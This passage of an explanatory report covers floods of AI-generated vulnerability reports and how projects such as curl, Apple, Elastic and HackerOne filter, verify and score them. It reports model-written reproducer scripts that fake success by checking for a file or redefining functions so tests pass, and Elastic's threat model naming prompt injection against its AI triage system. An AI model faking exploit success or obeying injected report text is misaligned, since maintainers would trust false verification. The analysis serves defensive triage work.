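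A stricter rule is to require a patch. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May that people using the same AI tools were flooding its security list with duplicates. He told them to read the documentation and "create a patch too", as Help Net Security reported. In the strictest version, a report counts only once the project has merged its patch. Senders can't meet that requirement alone, but a maintainer still has to review every attempt. curl has had this problem with ordinary code changes. In October it cut the number of proposed changes a contributor may have open at once to two, because so many AI-assisted ones were arriving with explanations their senders didn't seem to understand (Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026). Requiring a merged patch also excludes people who can find a flaw but can't fix it, and the patch may reveal the flaw before users have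 the update.

Apple uses a form of proof that is much harder to fake. It places values called Target Flags in protected parts of its operating systems, and a researcher can retrieve one to show that an attack worked. For an attack that gains the powers of the kernel, the core of the system, Apple's bounty guidelines require the researcher to submit the flag and the code that captured it. Each false claim then takes a lot of work, because the sender needs a working attack for every report. But flags don't exist for every kind of flaw, and a newcomer may recognize a dangerous mistake without being able to exploit it.

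### Apple's cap and Bynario

In June 2026 Apple limited how many new reports a researcher may have open at once. The *Financial Times* publicized the rule around the start of August, and 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* gives the details. Researchers who reach the limit face a 30-day cooling-off period but can ask for a higher quota. Apple said such requests were easy to make and ensured that "critical reports reach our security teams". It did not disclose the limit.

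The rule soon blocked reports from Bynario, a serious seven-person security company in Milan. Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential macOS flaws in three weeks. It had sent Apple eight reports in 2025, one of which led to a fix that November, and five more in 2026 before the system stopped accepting its submissions. The findings it could not send included a privilege-escalation chain, a series of flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. According to 9to5Mac, Apple contacted the company because of the newspaper's reporting.

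Accounts differ on which flaw the cap blocked. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, says it was in Screen Sharing, the macOS feature for controlling a Mac from another computer, and puts the flaw's estimated black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, also links the case to Screen Sharing and to the flaw numbered CVE-2026-43760.

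The dates are hard to reconcile. According to a timeline in *No Country for Old Passwords*, by Calif, another security team, Bynario reported CVE-2026-43760 before 27 July, when Apple released the fix. But Apple was still reviewing the escalation chain when the *Financial Times* published its story. In *Inside the screensharingd Bugs*, Fitzl warns that several Screen Sharing flaws from those weeks are easy to confuse. The cap may have briefly delayed the Screen Sharing report, or it may have blocked a different finding.

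Either way, Apple had reason to want this team's reports. On 6 August it released an emergency update for a single flaw, which let anyone who could reach a Mac's Screen Sharing service over the network sign in without the password. Apple credited Bynario's founder with reporting it. Whether the cap delayed that report is unknown.

A cap on open reports also means that a researcher who reaches it can file new reports only as fast as the company closes old ones. Apple says in its guidelines that it resolves most reports within 90 days. Suppose the cap were five and each report stayed open for the full 90 days. A researcher could file about 20 reports a year, and a team with 50 findings would submit the last of them more than two years after the first. The cap would delay the teams that find the most flaws the longest, unless the company granted them a larger quota.

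Someone with no reputation to protect can get around a cap on reports by opening more accounts or packing many claims into one report. A cap is one of the gentler rules for newcomers, since it doesn't affect those with a single flaw to report, but it is one of the harshest for productive specialists, the reporters a company most needs to keep.

### Track records and deposits

A reputation rule could give those specialists more leeway. Shubham Shah, a respected researcher who co-founded the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security that he couldn't see himself continuing to send his best work to programmes that fail to distinguish him from someone with no credibility. In late July GitHub added tiers to its bounty programme that base a researcher's initial access on their track record. Stenberg expects curl to need something similar eventually, perhaps a system that considers how a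 reporter has behaved toward other projects.

A strict threshold would exclude or delay most of curl's reporters, though, because most of its reports come from people who have never written to the project before. A good score is also weak evidence that a sender is reliable. Under HackerOne's scoring, a sender with seven real findings and nine "not applicable" ones still has a net gain of four points, and AI tools make it easier to collect the seven real findings. A patient attacker could also build a good record by reporting small, genuine bugs before sending a malicious report.

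A deposit would directly raise the cost of sending a report. A reader commenting on Stenberg's February talk on the news site LWN proposed charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each one that proves real. A sender would break even if half their reports were real. At curl's confirmed rate of about 15 percent, they would lose an average of $7 per report. In Contrast's example from the previous section, an AI scan produced possible flaws for about nine cents each, so a $10 charge would raise the cost of sending one more than a hundredfold.

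The charge would be far too small to pay for the review, since $10 buys about eight minutes of an engineer's time at the wage in the same example. It would help by making people think before they send a report. But honest reporters would also have to risk money to do the project a favour, and some of them are minors, live in countries with poor access to international payments, or want to stay anonymous. Some would probably give up or publish the flaw instead. A deposit also does little to stop a criminal who wants to bury a report about a flaw worth $100,000, because a thousand junk reports would cost only $10,000.

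### Slower queues and closed programmes

A project can review unproven claims later instead of refusing them. Apple partly does this. A report with a Target Flag qualifies for an accelerated award, which Apple processes after confirming the research, even if there is no fix yet. Apple may also stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions, including unvalidated AI findings. During that period, it will still read a report that captures the relevant flag or includes a packaged virtual copy of the system that demonstrates the problem. Ticong argues for a similar exception to the cap, with faster review for reports that Apple can reproduce or that come from researchers with good records.

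A poorly argued report of a real flaw can still get through a slow queue eventually, but only if someone reaches the end of the queue. When reports arrive faster than the team can read them, the slow queue grows every week, and being placed in it amounts to rejection without notice. As reproducers become easier to make, the fast queue fills up as well.

Several programmes have closed or paused. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that pays for flaws found in widely used open-source software, had stopped taking new submissions by early May because of the number of AI-generated reports, according to Paganini. The file-sharing company Nextcloud paused its programme until it could screen reports better (*AI generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs*). curl announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports between 1 July and 3 August 2026 (*curl project pauses vulnerability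 reporting for July 2026*).

Google followed on 1 October, when its open-source bounty stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself (Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The programme dates from 2022, covers projects such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular, and paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google attributed this change to "a significant rise in automated submissions", most of them invalid. It still considers reports submitted before that date and reports about the supply chain, meaning weaknesses in how it stores and builds the code (Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It referred other researchers to its remaining bounties or to a programme that pays for security improvements, and promised an update in the first quarter of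 2027.

Closing a programme to reports is the only rule here that a mass sender can't get round, at least within that programme. It also shuts out everyone else, and the flaws remain for attackers to find.

### Handling minor flaws in public

curl's next step kept reporting open and changed who could help with the work. After the burst of about ten reports a day in mid-October, the security team decided that from 26 October reporters should file low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub. HackerOne remains for high and critical flaws, and for reporters who aren't sure. If the team rates a private report below high, it closes and publishes it, and asks the sender to file it again in public.

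Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work, though he doesn't expect each report to take less of it. He had noticed that whenever curl announced a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers immediately used AI tools to look for omissions in the fixes. If the fixes are public from the start, some of that checking can happen before the release. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, called the policy a great idea and encouraged other open-source projects to adopt something similar.

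The most obvious danger is that someone posts a serious flaw in public by mistake. Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem and serious flaws are rare. Before the one it fixed in October, curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. A less serious problem in the first days was that reporters often didn't mention security in their issue titles. Maintainers had to spot the security reports themselves, and Stenberg asked readers to speak up if the team missed one.

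The curl team considered dismissing low-severity flaws altogether but decided against it because a reporter can appeal to the CVE programme, and if curl refuses an identifier for an actual vulnerability, someone else will assign one. Stenberg instead intends to reject more reports of flaws that wouldn't hurt any real user, such as those that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use.

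Public filing barely slows a mass sender, who can submit public issues as easily as private reports. Someone who wants the security team to review a trivial bug privately can also label it "high", and the team must then look at it before sending it back.

### The objection to gates

Casey Ellis, whose account of never-miss queues appears above, objects to most of these rules. He accepts limits on AI-assisted reports, low-reputation researchers or the number of open reports as a way to buy time, but considers them "a bandaid at best" as a lasting answer. Ellis argues that a person who has found a vulnerability has found a risk that somebody needs to know about, and that the bottleneck is in processing reports. He would improve report quality by educating researchers and giving them better tools.

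Bynario's case supports him, especially since Apple has the money to hire more reviewers. His argument is weaker for a project run by a handful of people, such as curl. Stenberg wrote in October that all of its key maintainers felt strained and overloaded, and that "we *must* act to survive". The project can't expand its review capacity to match that of outsiders.

Accepting every report also loses real ones when the team can't keep up. Suppose 100 reports arrive in a week, 15 of them real, and the team has time to read 50. If it picks them at random, it will find 7.5 real ones on average. If a rule turns away 60 of the false reports and three of the real ones, the team can read all 37 that remain and find the 12 real ones among them.

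In this example the rule does more good than harm if it turns away fewer than about half the real reports, because the overloaded queue would have lost half of them anyway. If the team could read all 100, the rule would save it some time but cause it to miss three real flaws. Ellis is therefore right about organizations that can read every report, but the maintainers are right about the rest. A team that reads the most promising reports first would lose fewer real ones without a rule than this example suggests, so a rule would have to turn away fewer real reports to be worth adopting.

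### Comparing the rules

The comparison below assumes a newcomer who has one real flaw to report and no reporting history, and a mass sender who has capable AI tools and is willing to lie and open extra accounts.

| Rule | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to a mass sender |
|---|---|---|
| Declare AI use | Seconds, and perhaps suspicion | None |
| Bans | None, unless the team misjudges the report | A new account |
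| Public shaming | Fear of ridicule for an honest mistake | Little under a pseudonym |
| No payment | The reward | The whole motive, if it was money |
| Reproducer | Minutes with AI tools, possibly days without | A prompt or two per report |
| Merged patch | Programming skill and a long wait | Some effort per patch, plus the maintainers' time |
| Target Flag | Often more skill than a beginner has | A working attack for every report |
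| Cap on open reports | None for a single report | More accounts |
| Reputation threshold | Exclusion or delay | Time to build a record |
| Deposit of $10 | $10 at risk, and a way to pay | $10 for every false report |
| Slow queue for unproven claims | A wait, possibly an endless one | A reproducer |
| Public filing of minor flaws | Mistakes are visible to everyone | Almost none |
| Closed programme | Exclusion | Exclusion |

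Only the deposit and the Target Flag place a substantial burden on each additional false report while leaving the programme open. Newcomers need money for the deposit or skill for the flag, so a project that adopts either still needs a slower route for people who have neither.

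## Checking whether a reported flaw is real

Even with strict intake rules, a team still has to find out which of the remaining reports are true. Checks range from glancing at the form, which takes seconds, to carrying out the attack on a separate machine, which can take hours. The table lists the usual checks from fastest to slowest.

| Check | What it catches | What can pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and scope | Vague reports, excluded products | Fluent inventions |
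| Named functions and versions | Code that doesn't exist | Real code that the reporter misread |
| Duplicate search | Flaws already on record | The same flaw in other words, or one fixed without a public record |
| Reachability | Faults that no attacker can trigger | Claims too complex for the tools to settle |
| Security promises | Intended behaviour | Harm only in set-ups nobody uses |
| Running the reproducer | Invented crashes and debugger output | Scripts that prove something else |

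The cheapest check shouldn't always come first, because a check that rejects almost nothing saves little. Suppose check A takes *a* minutes and rejects a share *q* of reports, while check B takes *b* minutes and rejects a share *s*. If the checks are independent, running A first takes *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b* minutes per report on average, and running B first takes *b* + (1 − *s*) × *a*. A should therefore go first when

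*a* / *q* < *b* / *s*,

which means that A takes less time per report it rejects. A one-minute check that rejects 2 percent of reports takes 50 minutes per rejection. A ten-minute check that rejects 40 percent takes only 25, so it should come first.

Each check also rejects some real reports by mistake. If six checks in a row each reject 2 percent of the real reports that reach them, the team loses about 11 percent of real reports.

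### Completeness and the report's own words

A complete report names the affected component and version, explains what triggers the flaw, and describes what happened and what should have happened. A model can write all of this even if the flaw doesn't exist.

In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 security and non-security bug reports from 101 open-source projects. They rated about half of the reports that involved AI as highly complete, compared with a third of the others. Yet maintainers confirmed both groups at about the same rate when the researchers compared reports from the same project and quarter. However, the odds of confirmation were about a third lower for reports that didn't name the affected component.

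Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, tested how well models can separate valid from invalid reports using only the text. They collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which 1,400 were invalid. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek no examples and asked them to act as expert reviewers and label each report valid or invalid. They also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on four-fifths of the reports. The table gives results for the remaining 1,989, and its last row shows a rule that accepts every report.

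| Model | Accuracy | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 91% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 85% | 44% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 88% | 96% | 43% |
| Accept everything | 86% | 100% | 0% |

Accepting every report would have been more accurate than using GPT-5 or DeepSeek, because 86 percent of the public reports were valid. A real queue contains a far higher share of invalid reports. If 150 of 1,000 reports were real, GPT-5 at these rates would pass 137 real reports and 616 false ones, raising the share of real reports from 15 percent to 18 percent. These 2025 models saw no code, and newer ones may do better, but a well-written false report gives any reader few clues that it is false.

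GPT-5 became much better at rejecting invalid reports when it could see how reviewers had decided similar cases. For reports of information disclosure, the most common type, Zheng and colleagues drew up a list of reasons for rejection, such as public version numbers, test passwords, or intended behaviour. They then gave GPT-5 up to three similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections. It caught 86 percent of the invalid reports, up from 29 percent, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Giving it only the programme's list of products in scope lowered its accuracy from 78 to 70 percent. Those lists mostly contain web addresses, which don't help a model judge whether a leaked file matters.

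### Names, versions and quoted code

Searching the source code for the function a report names takes about a minute and would have exposed the fake HTTP/3 exploit that curl received in May 2025. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025) looked thorough because it included a rule for detecting the attack on a network, advice on hardening other software, and a summary that rated the risk as high. None of these is evidence that the flaw exists.

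A name search doesn't help when the reporter has misread real code. In *Cookie Max-Age Integer Overflow Vulnerability*, a reporter claimed that curl added two numbers without checking whether the sum was too large to store. Someone has to read the code quoted in the report to notice that it includes this check and caps the result if the sum would overflow.

Invented debugger output is harder to spot if it refers to real functions. A triager can compare the line numbers in a crash trace with the source code of the stated version, but a forger can copy the right numbers from the public code. Running the program again is the only reliable test.

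### Finding duplicates

The simplest automatic way to find duplicate reports is to compare where programs crash. The system described in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), which finds and patches flaws automatically, treats two crashes as duplicates if they occur at the same line of the same source file. One flaw can cause crashes in several places, so the method misses some duplicates. It can also merge two different flaws that cause crashes in the same shared function.

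According to HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, the company compares the text of a new report, and where possible its screenshots, with earlier reports to the same programme. This can match reports of flaws that don't crash anything, but it may also match reports that describe different bugs in similar words. Splunk, which makes software for searching and monitoring computer systems, has a stricter rule. Its system may call a report a duplicate only if it shares both the root cause and the affected operation with an earlier one, as Nitu explains in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*. Strictness makes sense because a team that wrongly marks a new flaw as a duplicate believes someone is already dealing with it.

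Searches of past reports and advisories also miss flaws that a project fixed without announcing them. A model that learned from the project's code history can report such a flaw as new. According to the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), no public record will contradict the report and no lookup can detect it. A team can still catch it by running the reproducer on the current version, where it should fail to trigger the flaw.

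### Reachability and security promises

A fault in the code matters to security only if an attacker can trigger it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a function that crashes when it receives a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. Before investigating further, a maintainer should check whether any supported use of the software can pass a null pointer to that function.

Tools that can help include static analysis, which traces possible paths through the code without running it; fuzzing, which feeds the program huge numbers of generated inputs; and symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to the fault. Ding and colleagues list the limitations of these tools. CodeQL, a common static analyser, can fail to follow complex memory layouts and indirect function calls. Fuzzers have trouble getting past a check for a specific sequence of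 bytes. Symbolic execution often runs out of time, because each extra yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths. An input that triggers the fault is strong evidence that the flaw is real, but the fault may still be reachable even if a tool finds no such input.

The behaviour must also break a promise the project makes about its software. Projects state these promises in a threat model, which describes the possible attackers and what the software protects against. For example, if a program already requires full administrator rights, a report that its user can perform an administrator's actions does not describe a vulnerability. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, advises maintainers to give a language model the threat model and the report, and ask it which part of the threat model the flaw compromises.

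Checking reports against the project's threat model rules out many of those that teams now receive. Among the invalid AI-involved reports in the study by Liu and colleagues, maintainers rejected 25 percent at least partly because the behaviour was expected and 23 percent because it was out of scope. Invented functions have become rare at curl, so this check may rule out more reports per minute of work than searching for function names. CNCF recommends it as a quick first pass before anyone tries to reproduce the flaw. If the threat model is incomplete, however, a team can reject a real flaw because nobody thought of that attacker.

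### Running the reproducer

A reproducer is code from a stranger, so a team should run it on an isolated, disposable machine. Even if the reproducer runs perfectly, it may not prove anything about the project.

CNCF has seen reproducers that copy code out of the project and attack the copy, and others that are only a unit test, which tests one function on its own. A model can more easily write and break something that resembles the application than break the application itself, so CNCF takes such reproducers as a hint that the application is probably safe. *PoC-Gym* (2026), a study of model-written exploits, describes a script that reported success if a certain file existed, whether or not the attack had worked. Other scripts in the study used a function as intended and presented the normal result as an exploit. *SmartPoC* (2025), about programs that run on blockchains, warns that a model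 may redefine key functions so that its test passes.

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) measured how often scripts signal success without reproducing the vulnerability they target. It used a published set of 102 model-generated cases, each meant to reproduce a known vulnerability. When a script signalled success, Chen tried to run it again on a version of the software that contained the fix. Of the 30 cases with a conclusive result, 20 still signalled success. Chen also gave some scripts harmless input, and 7 of the 16 with a conclusive result still signalled success. Only two of the 102 cases passed every test.

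One script was supposed to trigger a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by sending a malformed message during a connection. Instead, it called an OpenSSL function directly with an empty argument, which crashes any version. A comment in the script described this as simulating the vulnerability. Another script successfully exploited Log4Shell, a well-known 2021 flaw, but reported failure because it checked for a file that the attack never created.

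The 20-in-30 result comes from a single benchmark and probably overstates the problem even there, because Chen included cases in which the old software archives supplied no fix, and a script should still succeed on an unfixed version. In ordinary use, Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected eight of 34 reproducers known to be AI-generated (24 percent), compared with 5 percent of the others.

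A team can use Chen's two tests on new reports. The test with a harmless input requires no fix. For the other test, the team can write a small patch, or use the sender's, and see whether the signal disappears. curl writes a first patch during assessment, which partly serves as this kind of check.

*Antiproof* (2026) proposes that the checker, not the sender, define success. The checker sets a challenge inside a copy of the target system, and the attack must solve it, much as Apple's Target Flags require a researcher to retrieve a protected value. Reviewers then need to examine the checker once per type of attack, instead of examining every script.

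A failed reproduction is weaker evidence than a successful one. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) notes that even professional teams struggle to reproduce published vulnerabilities, because the reports leave out necessary details. A team that can't reproduce a plausible flaw should therefore ask about the reporter's version and settings before closing the report.

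Senders can do much of this checking themselves. Before submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had found, Liu and colleagues reran each reproducer on the latest version and checked that it used the software as documented. Maintainers had confirmed 37 and rejected two by the time of writing. All 53 came from fuzzing, which starts from an actual failure, so other methods might not do as well.

### How models reason wrongly

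The survey by Ding and colleagues describes several mistakes that can affect both the model that writes a report and the one that triages it.

- A model may invent a flaw in safe code because the question implies that there is one.
- It may judge code by its appearance. Renaming variables can change its verdict, and the names of memory functions such as "malloc" can make safe code seem suspicious.
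- It may lose track of data that passes through several functions. Asking it to reason step by step helps with a flaw inside one function but much less when the path crosses three or more.
- It may run a tool incorrectly, misread the output or make the output up.

Invented tool output is especially dangerous in triage because the team may believe its own system has verified the claim. Liu and colleagues recommend that triage bots record the code versions they inspected, the commands they ran and the results, so a maintainer can repeat the work. Much of the survey's evidence concerns models from 2022 to 2025, so these mistakes are probably less frequent now, but a team can still test for each one.

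Ding and colleagues also propose a score for how well a report supports its claim. An expert lists the *k* conditions that must all hold for the flaw to exist, and the score is the share of them for which the report offers specific evidence:

score = (conditions with specific evidence) / *k*.

A typical memory flaw might depend on four conditions: the attacker's data enters through a public interface, it reaches a dangerous operation without an effective check, the operation can be triggered in realistic circumstances, and the memory block is too small. A report that points to exact code for two of these conditions scores 0.5. The score counts evidence whether or not it is true, so invented debugger output would raise it. The list of conditions is more useful than the score because it gives the triager specific things to check.

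### Elastic's system

Elastic, a company that makes search and security software, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 and 2025. A senior engineer takes 30 to 60 minutes to assess a typical one. In response, Elastic built a triage system, which had been running for several weeks when the company's *Agents vs. agents* (Kakavas, 2026) described it in August.

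HackerOne's own AI triage comes first, and only reports that it marks for validation reach Elastic's system. A workflow then starts a small temporary machine on which Claude, Anthropic's language model, analyses the report in eight stages:

1. Summarize the claim, the product and the supposed harm.
2. Decide whether it is a security problem or a misunderstanding.
3. Work out who the realistic attacker is, what access they already have, and whether the flaw gives them anything more.
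4. Check that Elastic supports the product and version.
5. Score the severity independently of the reporter.
6. Decide whether the system can reproduce the flaw automatically.
7. Recommend reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it, or asking for more information.
8. Look for signs that the analysis has simply adopted the reporter's view.

Elastic's rules guide these stages. For example, several of its products fetch web addresses by design, so a report of this behavior is valid only if the request bypasses a security control or comes from a user who shouldn't be able to make it. A single request that crashes a server is a valid bug, but flooding the server with thousands of requests is out of scope. About 40 percent of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe such floods. The system also uses Elastic's past acceptance rate for each category of report,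 and it requires more evidence for categories with a low rate.

Claude then does a separate review, in which it reads the original report and forms an opinion before it sees the analysis. It can agree with the analysis, correct details or disagree. If it disagrees, the system stops and gives both opinions to an engineer. In Elastic's tests, the review caught problems such as inflated severity in roughly 15 percent of cases. Because Claude does both the analysis and the review, both may miss the same problems.

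If the analysis recommends reproducing the flaw, a larger machine installs the relevant Elastic products and runs the reporter's steps. The machine that analyses reports never runs a stranger's code, and the larger machine has no access to the collection of past reports. Both machines shut down after 30 minutes. The system posts its findings as an internal comment on HackerOne, and an engineer decides what to tell the reporter and whether to open a ticket for the developers.

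Elastic's threat model for the system covers six dangers:

- Prompt injection, which Elastic considers the most likely attack
- Theft of passwords and access keys
- Reports that gradually shift the system's idea of what is valid
- Code that escapes from its isolated environment
- Steps that install malicious software
- Waste of computing power, for instance to mine cryptocurrency

The main protection is that Claude can't act outside the system. It writes its results to storage, and a separate program, which holds the HackerOne access key, posts them. The test script runs without internet access on one processor core, with 512 megabytes of memory and a five-minute limit. The system doesn't learn from the reports it handles, so a series of misleading ones can't retrain it.

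Analyzing a report costs $0.50 to $1.15, and trying to reproduce the flaw costs another $0.80 to $4.90, mostly in fees for using Claude. Elastic puts the typical total at roughly $2. If its system tries to reproduce 30 percent of reports, the average cost per report is $0.74 to $2.62. Elsewhere Kakavas writes that the analysis rejects about 70 percent of reports and that the system tries to reproduce about 40 percent of the rest. That would be only 12 percent of all reports, at an average cost of $0.60 to $1.74. Either average is much less than the cost of half an hour of an engineer's time, but an engineer still has to read every result. About half of the attempts confirm the flaw. The others often fail because the reporter tested an old version.

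### What 85 percent agreement means

Elastic tuned the system by comparing its recommendations with staff decisions on past reports. Over five rounds on a sample of 300 reports, Elastic examined every error and added rules, which raised agreement from 75 to 84 percent. Precision, presumably the share of the reports the system would accept that staff had also accepted, rose from 52 to 68 percent. Elastic then ran the system on all 3,317 reports in its history, found weaknesses that had not appeared in the sample, and adjusted the rules again. The published agreement rate of 85 percent comes from 764 reports with known outcomes, so the system disagreed with staff on about 115 of them.

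Kakavas writes that disagreements tend to concern flaws that depend on how a customer has set up the product, but he doesn't break the 115 down into false alarms and missed reports. In the run on the full history, the system accepted too many reports of injection flaws, where an attacker's input runs as a command. It rejected too many valid reports of cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another person's browser. Access control was the hardest category.

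The figures for the sample of 300 show how much a single percentage can hide. Agreement of 84 percent means 48 errors. If staff had accepted *R* of the reports and the system missed *M* of those, it correctly accepted *R* − *M* and wrongly accepted 48 − *M*. A precision of 68 percent then requires

(*R* − *M*) / (*R* + 48 − 2*M*) = 0.68.

Elastic doesn't publish *R*, but the equation gives *M* for any value of it.

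| Reports staff had accepted, of 300 | Reports the system missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37 | 62% |
| 75 | 24 | 32% |
| 90 | 11 | 12% |

The same agreement and the same precision are therefore compatible with missing one accepted report in eight or more than half of them.

The staff's decisions may also be wrong, so agreeing with them doesn't make a system accurate. If an engineer closed a report of a real flaw and the system would too, that counts as a success. Human decisions are also inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes. In 60 percent of the pairs the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome, and in 25 percent the one with the lower reputation did. This may be partly because accepted reports raise a reporter's reputation, and some pairs came from different programmes with different rules.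 Still, a system tuned to match past decisions will copy any bias they contain.

The 85 percent may also be too high because Elastic may have tested the system on reports it had already used to tune the rules. Elastic tuned them on its whole history of reports, and Kakavas doesn't say that it set the 764 reports aside first. He acknowledges that performance on new reports is what matters and promises to publish it.

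Kakavas argues that the system's errors affect efficiency and not safety, because a person reviews each report before Elastic acts on it. That is true only if the reviewer notices when the system wrongly recommends rejection. The system is meant to let an engineer decide in minutes, and Kakavas says that adopting a report's framing is the biggest source of error for both people and AI. An engineer who starts from a confident analysis by Claude could adopt its framing in the same way.

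### Splunk and HackerOne

Splunk's system also needs positive evidence to reject a report as a duplicate, a false positive or a result of the customer's own settings. To conclude that the software works as designed, it must find support in the documentation, the source code, the configuration or a test run. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the system stops and marks the case as incomplete. This should reduce missed reports, but it leaves people with more unfinished cases.

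Nitu mainly argues that a model needs information about the product, including its structure, common false alarms and supported settings, and that a more expensive model won't make up for missing information. The result for information disclosure in Zheng and colleagues' study supports this. Two AI reviewers assess the code separately, on different models where available, and the system handles at most three reports per session to avoid mixing up their evidence. If all the evidence is there, the system posts a verdict to Splunk's internal ticket without waiting for approval. People can change the verdict, and they decide on rewards and talk to reporters.

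Nitu claims that the system is up to 20 times faster than manual triage, which takes two or three hours per report and sometimes more than six. The speedup figure comes from his own tests, and he publishes no error rates. He scorns claims such as "99% confidence" that don't specify what was measured, and prefers to track changed verdicts, reopened cases and wrong duplicate matches. By the end of two months of testing, the earlier kinds of mismatch had stopped appearing in the runs he reviewed. This shows he had fixed the errors he knew about, but his results wouldn't include wrongly rejected reports that no reviewer recognized.

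HackerOne combines AI agents with its own analysts. In October 2025 it launched four agents, for urgent reports, duplicates, completeness and past decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an agent usually reviews a report within 5 to 15 minutes. The agent can send the report to analysts for validation, leave it for a person to sort, or act on it by asking the reporter for more information or closing the case.

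HackerOne's documents contradict each other on whether its agent can close a report without human approval. *Agentic Signal Enrichment* states that a person must review and apply every recommendation, but *How Hai Triage Works* states that the agent can automatically close a report as a duplicate, informative, spam or not applicable. HackerOne (2026) also promises human oversight of "sensitive actions" by default, but its examples are paying rewards and changing a programme's scope, not closing reports. This matters to customers such as Elastic, whose careful analysis never begins if the agent closes a real report by itself.

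The agent also tries to reproduce some flaws in an isolated browser, and takes screenshots as evidence. It reports success, failure if it couldn't trigger the flaw, or an inconclusive result if it couldn't test the flaw properly. The target must be in scope and accessible in a web browser without a login, and the flaw must be of a supported type, so a memory flaw in a code library like curl wouldn't qualify.

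HackerOne's marketing page *Hai Triage* puts the share of invalid submissions at 60 to 80 percent. SiliconANGLE reported that users in prelaunch tests saved up to 40 hours or more a month. Both figures are HackerOne's own claims, and neither measures how many real reports its agents reject.

### Triage at Node.js

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript outside a browser, relies more on the judgement of individual maintainers. One of them writes in *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) of receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI. The project usually gets three to five duplicates as well. The newsletter quotes Linus Torvalds, who explains that private reporting makes duplication worse because reporters can't see what others have sent.

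The maintainer works with an AI agent that runs on a virtual machine and fetches the report from HackerOne. The main question is whether the behaviour falls within the project's threat model, and usually it doesn't. The maintainer repeatedly challenges the agent's conclusions until the agent either writes a long explanation of why the report is invalid or, less often, convinces the maintainer that the flaw is real.

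Arguing with an agent can expose weak reasoning, but it isn't an independent check. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside facts, so an agent may change a correct answer as easily as a wrong one when challenged. A test run, or a second agent that hasn't seen the argument, would give the maintainer better evidence.

The maintainer has become much stricter after accepting too many false reports, and would now rather push back too hard than accept another, even at the risk of missing a real flaw. The maintainer is also much more attentive once it is clear that they are dealing with a person, which disadvantages honest reporters who let AI write for them.

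## Rating severity and ordering the queue

A team that can't dismiss a report still has to decide how soon to deal with it. The order hardly matters if the team clears its queue every day. But if 60 reports are waiting and the team handles five a day, a dangerous flaw could get attention on the first day or the twelfth, depending on its place in the queue.

The earlier rule for spending review time requires an estimate of the loss from missing a real flaw, and teams usually base that estimate on a severity rating. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* explains that the standard score measures severity, not risk. The score leaves out how exposed a particular organisation is and whether anyone is attacking it, so the rating provides only part of what the estimate needs.

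### How CVSS works

The standard score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. A rater chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, and a fixed formula turns these values into a number from 0 to 10. The table applies version 3.1 to a flaw that lets any logged-in user of a web service overwrite files on its server. The weights are listed in *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025).

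| Metric | Question | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can someone attack? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does the attack need special conditions? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | Low | 0.62 |
| User interaction | Must another person do something? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Does the harm cross into something under a different security authority? | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
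| Confidentiality | How much protected data can the attacker read? | None | 0 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far can the attacker disrupt the service? | None | 0 |

The first four weights give the exploitability score:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835.

The last three give the impact score:

6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] = 3.595.

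The sum is 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5. In the bands published by NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical, so the flaw is medium.

Now suppose the rater makes two debatable choices. The first is to change confidentiality from none to high, reasoning that an attacker who can overwrite files could eventually read them too. This raises the score to 8.1, which is rated high. The second is to mark the scope as changed, which applies a steeper formula and raises the score to 9.6, which is rated critical and is two levels above the original rating.

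### curl's four levels

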